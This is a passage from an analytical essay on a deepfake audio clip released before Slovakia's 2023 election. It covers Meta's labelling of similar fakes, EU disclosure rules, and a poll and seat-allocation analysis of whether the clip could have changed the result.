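Within months, a very similar recording appeared under the new system. In October 2024, less than two weeks before a parliamentary election in Iraqi Kurdistan, a media outlet with about four million Facebook followers posted a two-minute recording in which the brothers Bafel and Qubad Talabani seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The brothers belong to one of the region's two main parties, and the outlet was affiliated with its rival. The post had subtitles in Sorani Kurdish and English and received about 200,000 views.

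The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* describes how Meta handled a post containing a recording of that alleged call. Two users reported the post, and Meta closed both reports without human review. An internal system also flagged the post as likely to go viral, but Meta dropped the check because the post was not spreading fast enough. Meanwhile, Meta's election team found three other posts with the same recording, which had over 1.5 million views in total. It consulted a news organisation and another outside partner, who noticed stilted dialogue and disjointed background sound and also used AI detectors. Meta then put a "High Risk" label on these three posts, warning that the content might be digitally created or altered, but did not label the first post.

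Meta said that labelling every copy could mean labelling posts that exposed the fake. The Oversight Board was unconvinced and ordered a label on the first post too, because it thought labelling only some copies could lead people to trust the others. The Board also learned that Meta could automatically identify AI-made still images but not audio or video, and relied on users to disclose AI use in those.

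Meta's response, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), dates the decision 19 June 2025 and says the company has changed its internal guidance. When Meta labels a recording "High Risk", it now also labels the identical copies it finds, except those that people share to condemn or debunk the recording.

Slovakia had one advantage over Iraqi Kurdistan, where Meta had no Kurdish-speaking fact-checkers available. The difference was important because the two kinds of warning have different effects:

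| Measure | Covers fake audio | Effect on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated-media policy in 2023 | No | Meta removes it |
| Fact-checkers' rating of false or altered | Yes | A warning screen hides it, and it ranks lower |
| "High Risk" label | Yes | A label appears on it, with no effect on ranking |

Meta can apply a "High Risk" label without waiting for a fact-checker to publish an article, so the label could be faster than AFP's rating was. But the label alone is weaker, because the recording plays without an extra click and Facebook can continue to recommend it.

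### The rules in late 2026

As of August 2026, Meta's *Misinformation* policy covers "realistic-sounding audio". It allows Meta to label such a recording if it creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on a matter of public importance, and to reject it as an advertisement, but does not require Meta to do either. People who post realistic audio that has been digitally created or altered must disclose this, and Meta may penalise them if they do not. The disclosure rule would hardly have helped with Marček. He said he picked his posts from the messages he received, so he could have claimed not to know that this recording was fake.

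Meta has turned to Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts, in the United States, but outside organisations still fact-check posts in many other countries. A new recording in Slovakia could therefore still receive both a false rating and a "High Risk" label. The Oversight Board (2026) considered this combination in a later case about an altered video, which Meta had sent to fact-checkers and temporarily ranked lower. The Board agreed that the post should stay up but said it also needed a "High-Risk" label because it could deceive the public during a significant event. Temporary demotion would have been useful on 28 September 2023 because it can slow the spread of a recording while fact-checkers are still reviewing it.

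EU rules have also become more specific. In 2024 the Commission issued election guidelines under the DSA that recommend labelling disinformation and limiting the spread of deceptive AI-made content. The guidelines are formally voluntary, but the Commission's head of DSA enforcement told platforms that any alternative measures had to be "equal or better", according to a Meta record that the House Judiciary Committee published.

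Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has a separate duty to disclose that it is artificial, at the latest when a person first sees or hears it. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed in 2025 to delay parts of the Act, but the delay it proposed for deepfakes concerned the machine-readable marks that AI companies must add, so the duty to disclose has probably applied since August. Under that rule, a party could hardly wait until the fifteenth second of a 20-second video to admit that the voices were fake, although the Act gives obvious satire more freedom in how it discloses this. The duty does not cover people who merely repost a deepfake, as Harabin and Marček did, and an anonymous forger has little reason to obey it.

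## Whether the clip changed the result

Smer won 681,017 votes and 42 of the 150 seats in parliament, and PS won 533,136 votes and 32 seats. These are the official figures from the State Election Commission's *Zápisnica Štátnej komisie pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán* (2023). Smer finished 147,881 votes ahead, or almost exactly five percentage points.

People suspected the clip had changed the result largely because Šimečka had seemed to be winning. *Beyond the deepfake hype* mentions his lead "in the polls" in one place and in the exit polls in another. The difference matters because pollsters finished the pre-election polls before the clip appeared and conducted the exit polls two days after it.

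### The polls before the clip and after it

Focus' *Volebné preferencie politických strán* (2023) showed Smer 1.4 points ahead of PS, and Ipsos' *Prieskum volebných preferencií politických strán* (2023) showed it 0.8 points ahead, both within the margin of error. NMS had PS ahead by 0.3 points, The Slovak Spectator reported in *Liberals top one of the last polls before the election*. AKO, Median and SANEP were also polling in the last full week of the campaign.

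| Agency | Dates in September | Smer | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25–26 | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Focus | 22–26 | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| AKO | 20–26 | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| Ipsos | 22–25 | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| SANEP | 17–25 | 22.6% | 16.1% |
| NMS | 21–24 | 19.4% | 19.7% |
| Focus exit poll | 30 | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| Median exit poll | 30 | 19.1% | 20.0% |
| Official result | 30 | 22.94% | 17.96% |

PS had no clear lead in the polls. It was ahead in two of the six, by 0.3 points each time. On average, the six polls put PS just above 18% and Smer just below 20%. PS's result was close to its average, while Smer beat its own by more than three points. If the clip had driven many voters away from PS, the party should have done visibly worse than its polls. PS may have been heading for a better result, since Ipsos had it gaining 2.6 points in a single week, and the clip may have stopped that rise. The polls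 provide no evidence that this happened, but they cannot rule it out.

The exit polls are even weaker evidence that the clip had an effect. According to The Slovak Spectator, Focus approached 20,000 people right after they voted, and Median surveyed 16,805. Any votes the clip changed had already been cast by then, so the lead that disappeared on election night was a polling error, which the clip could explain only if it made people less willing to admit how they had voted.

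Focus apparently accepted this. *Beyond the deepfake hype* cites an article from the daily Hospodárske noviny, published the day after the election, whose headline quotes the agency's director admitting, "We made a mistake". The usual explanation is that Smer's voters avoid pollsters. Żarna (2024), in *Wybrane przykłady dezinformacji podczas kampanii wyborczej do Rady Narodowej Republiki Słowackiej*, thinks many of them did not admit their choice. Dohnal (2023), in *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare*, summarises an analysis in which the daily Sme reached a similar conclusion and judged the exit polls much worse than the pre-election polls.

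This explanation fits Median's exit poll, which underestimated Smer by almost four points, but it fits Focus's less well. Focus missed Smer by only one point but overestimated PS by five and a half, probably mainly because PS voters were unusually willing to take part in the poll.

Slovak exit polls had made similar mistakes before anyone could clone a politician's voice. In 2010 they missed Smer's result by six to seven points, as the political scientist Kevin Deegan-Krause told Terenzani (2010) in *Last polls missed the voters' sentiment*. In 2020, as in 2023, an exit poll put Smer too low and PS too high. Focus had Smer at 14.9% and an alliance around PS at 9.7%, according to TASR's *OLaNO Thrashes Smer-SD in General Election; Markiza Exit Poll*. Smer got 18.3% and the alliance just under 7%.

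### Why an effect is still plausible

The clip may still have had an effect. It came out too late for pollsters to measure any change of mind before the vote, and many people who heard it already expected fraud. Two former officials with their own followings vouched for it or passed it on. Trust in the Slovak media was at a historic low, and De Nadal and Jančárik argue that people who distrust the media turn to alternative sources, where they might never see a denial in Denník N. The view counts also leave out email and private chats. Some copies stayed up on the open platforms too. Żarna says the 48 complaints to Meta that the Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats later wrote about were about this clip, and that Meta removed 13 of the videos, flagged another 13 and left 22 online.

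Many voters may also have been open to persuasion. The Dial reported that 30% were undecided a week before the clip appeared. Thirty percent of the people who voted is about 900,000, and if 8% of them had moved from PS to Smer, that would explain Smer's whole lead. But The Dial gives no source for the figure and doesn't define "undecided". In Focus's last poll, only 3.2% of respondents, equivalent to about 140,000 people, were likely to vote but had not chosen a party. The Dial's figure may include people who had a favourite but might still change their minds, or who weren't sure they would vote at all.

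Afifi makes the strongest academic claim, arguing in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that the fake audio played a key role in bringing disenchanted voters out for Fico. Afifi also calls the analysis speculative and hypothetical, because there was little data in early 2024, and asks for empirical research. The idea is reasonable, since anger at a supposedly stolen election could lead people to vote. But Ipsos had expected a turnout of 69%, and it was 68.5%. If the clip brought out many new Smer voters, about as many other people must have stayed at home. The clip could also have hurt Smer, because people who believe the count is fixed have less reason to vote.

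Żarna makes the weaker claim that disinformation in general certainly affected the result to some extent, but that nobody can determine how much. The article gives no measurement to support "certainly" either, and it covers the whole campaign, including the fake announcement about beer prices. In The Dial, Kundra writes that there is no way to definitively gauge the influence of a digitally altered video, but the subheading says that the video "swung" the election.

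### Other reasons why Smer won

De Nadal and Jančárik think the deepfake has distracted people from why Slovaks wanted to vote for Fico. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media profiles had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. In a 2020 survey they cite, almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother. By 2023 the country had taken in one of the EU's highest numbers of Ukrainian refugees per head, and 69% of people believed that refugees received preferential treatment. The previous government had collapsed in December 2022 after months of infighting. Fico promised order at home and no more weapons for Ukraine, which would have appealed to voters even without the fake recording.

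These conditions explain why about a fifth of voters already supported Smer before the clip, but they don't rule out that the clip added to that support. De Nadal and Jančárik themselves say it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake", and they warn equally against dismissing such fakes and panicking about them. Researchers who find that few people consume false news have often studied countries where people trust the media more than Slovaks do. Even a small group of believers can also have a large influence on politics.

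Research on later elections has mostly found that AI had less effect than people feared. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence from 2024 in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They concluded that commentators had overestimated AI's influence on results and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The reasons they give in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* include the difficulty of persuading large numbers of people and of reaching the ones a campaign wants. Calvet-Bademunt cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in several elections, including those in the UK and France.

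This makes a large effect in Slovakia less likely, but the evidence comes from other elections. The Slovak clip was released two days before the vote, in a country where many people already expected fraud, which is close to the worst case. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* also reports that AI had changed the information landscape less than expected, but it lists invented events that are hard to debunk among the real dangers.

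Tódová's impression suggests that the clip had a limited effect. According to Żarna, she said that her readers and friends knew the recording was a deepfake, while supporters of Smer and Republika were convinced it was real. She could only speak for the people she heard from, and she had also heard of university-educated people who believed it. But if she was broadly right, most of the people who believed the recording would not have voted for PS anyway.

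### How many voters it would have taken

A voter who switches from PS to Smer changes the gap between them by two votes, so 73,941 switchers would account for Smer's first place. If the clip only kept PS supporters at home, it would have had to deter 147,882 of them. It would also have had to sway 147,882 people if it only brought out new Smer voters or won Smer votes from parties other than PS.

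Barca's view counts for Facebook and Instagram, plus the views on Harabin's Telegram channel, total about 143,000. That is fewer than the number of PS voters who would have had to stay at home to change the result. Even if each view came from a different person, more than half of those people would have had to switch from PS to Smer for switching alone to change it.

Most viewers can't have been PS voters. Suppose that 143,000 different people saw the clip, all of them voted, and one in five had planned to vote for PS, roughly the party's share in its best polls. That makes 28,600 PS supporters. If all of them had switched to Smer, the gap would have changed by 57,200 votes, and Smer would still have won by about 90,700 without the clip. The real shift was probably smaller, since some people watched more than once, some did not vote, and Harabin and Marček had few liberals in their audience.

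The weak point of this calculation is that nobody counted the clip's audience. One can avoid the problem by ignoring views and considering how large an effect the clip would have needed to have on PS supporters as a group. If 73,941 people switched from PS because of the clip, the party would have had 607,077 voters without it. If people stayed at home instead, it would have had 681,018.

| Share of PS supporters who heard the clip | Share of those who must have switched to Smer | Share of those who must have stayed at home |
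|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 22% |
| Half | 24% | 43% |
| A quarter | 49% | 87% |
| A tenth | Impossible | Impossible |

For the clip to account for Smer's lead, about one in eight PS supporters would have had to switch to Fico's party, Smer, within two days, even if the clip had reached all of them. Some PS supporters could have stayed at home instead, and Smer could have gained new voters, but the clip would still have had to change whether or how at least 73,941 people voted. It would have to have been shared privately on an enormous scale and been unusually persuasive among the voters with most reason to distrust it.

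### Whether a smaller shift could have changed the government

Who governed depended on which parties could form a majority, not on which party came first. Before the vote, Richard Sulík, leader of the liberal party SaS, said the important question was whether Fico could reach 76 seats, not who won, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia might face post-election stalemate, poll shows*. Fico reached 79 with Hlas, which Peter Pellegrini and others had founded after leaving Smer, and the ultranationalist Slovak National Party (SNS).

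That majority was uncertain before the clip. The Slovak Spectator's *Only Fico can form a strong coalition govt, poll shows* reported a poll that gave the three parties 84 seats, but the last estimates gave them only 67 (Ipsos) and 69 (Focus). Both agencies expected Republika to enter parliament, and Hlas refused to govern with it.

Slovakia elects its whole parliament in one national district. A single party needs 5% of the vote to win seats, and votes for parties below the threshold don't count when seats are allocated. The Electoral Bulletins of the European Union describe how the allocation works. Officials divide the total votes of the successful parties by 151 to get a quota, give each party one seat for every full quota, and give the remaining seats to the parties with the largest remainders. This method gives exactly the seats that the parties won when applied to the official votes,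 so one can also use it to calculate whether slightly different votes would have changed the seats.

| What the clip would have had to do | Voters needed | Parliament without the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Move voters from PS to Smer | 49,386 | Smer, Hlas and SNS have 75 seats, one short of a majority |
| Win voters for SNS from other parties | 18,601 | SNS misses the threshold, and Smer and Hlas have at most 74 |
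| Move voters from Republika to Smer | 7,296 | Republika gets in, and Smer, Hlas and SNS have 73 |

Changing the government would therefore have taken a much smaller effect than changing the winner. The last row is the most surprising because it does not involve PS voters. Republika had averaged over 7% in the six polls and finished with 4.75%. Nationalists who believed that PS was stealing the election might well have left a small party for the strongest opponent of PS, and 7,296 people is only about 5% of the counted views.

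But the fact that the clip could have changed the result doesn't show that it did. Dohnal writes that polling agencies had already measured Republika's decline before the vote, so the party was losing support without the clip. SNS finished at 5.62%, slightly below its last Focus and Ipsos polls, which is not what one would expect if the clip had lifted it over the threshold. And if 7,296 votes were enough to change the result, many other things could also have changed it, such as a television debate or Fico's appeals to Republika's voters.

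Fico also needed Hlas, Pellegrini's party, to agree to a coalition. Hlas could instead have formed a majority without Smer by joining PS, SaS and the Christian Democrats, which would have given the four parties 82 seats, but it chose Fico.

### The study that nobody has published

None of the works on the case reports a survey that connects hearing the clip with how people voted. Ideally, researchers would have asked a group of voters about their voting plans before 28 September, then asked the same people right after the election whether and where they had heard the clip, whether they believed it, whether they had seen a denial, and how they voted. They could then have compared people who heard it with people of similar age, region and earlier party preference who did not.

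An ordinary survey would have reached too few people who had seen the clip. The counted views amount to about 3% of registered voters, so a sample of 1,000 people would have included around 30 who had seen it, and only a handful of those would have been PS supporters. In a survey today, many people could no longer say when they first heard the recording, because it became famous after the vote.

Platform data could still help answer part of the question, if the platforms have kept it. Meta had records of which accounts played the clip before the polls closed and roughly where those users lived. Researchers could use them to check whether Smer beat its earlier results by more where the clip spread widely, but they would have to allow for the likelihood that it spread best where people already disliked PS. An experiment could test persuasion separately by playing the recording to a random half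 of a group of volunteers and comparing the two halves' opinions of PS, although it would now be hard to find Slovaks who have never heard that it was fake.
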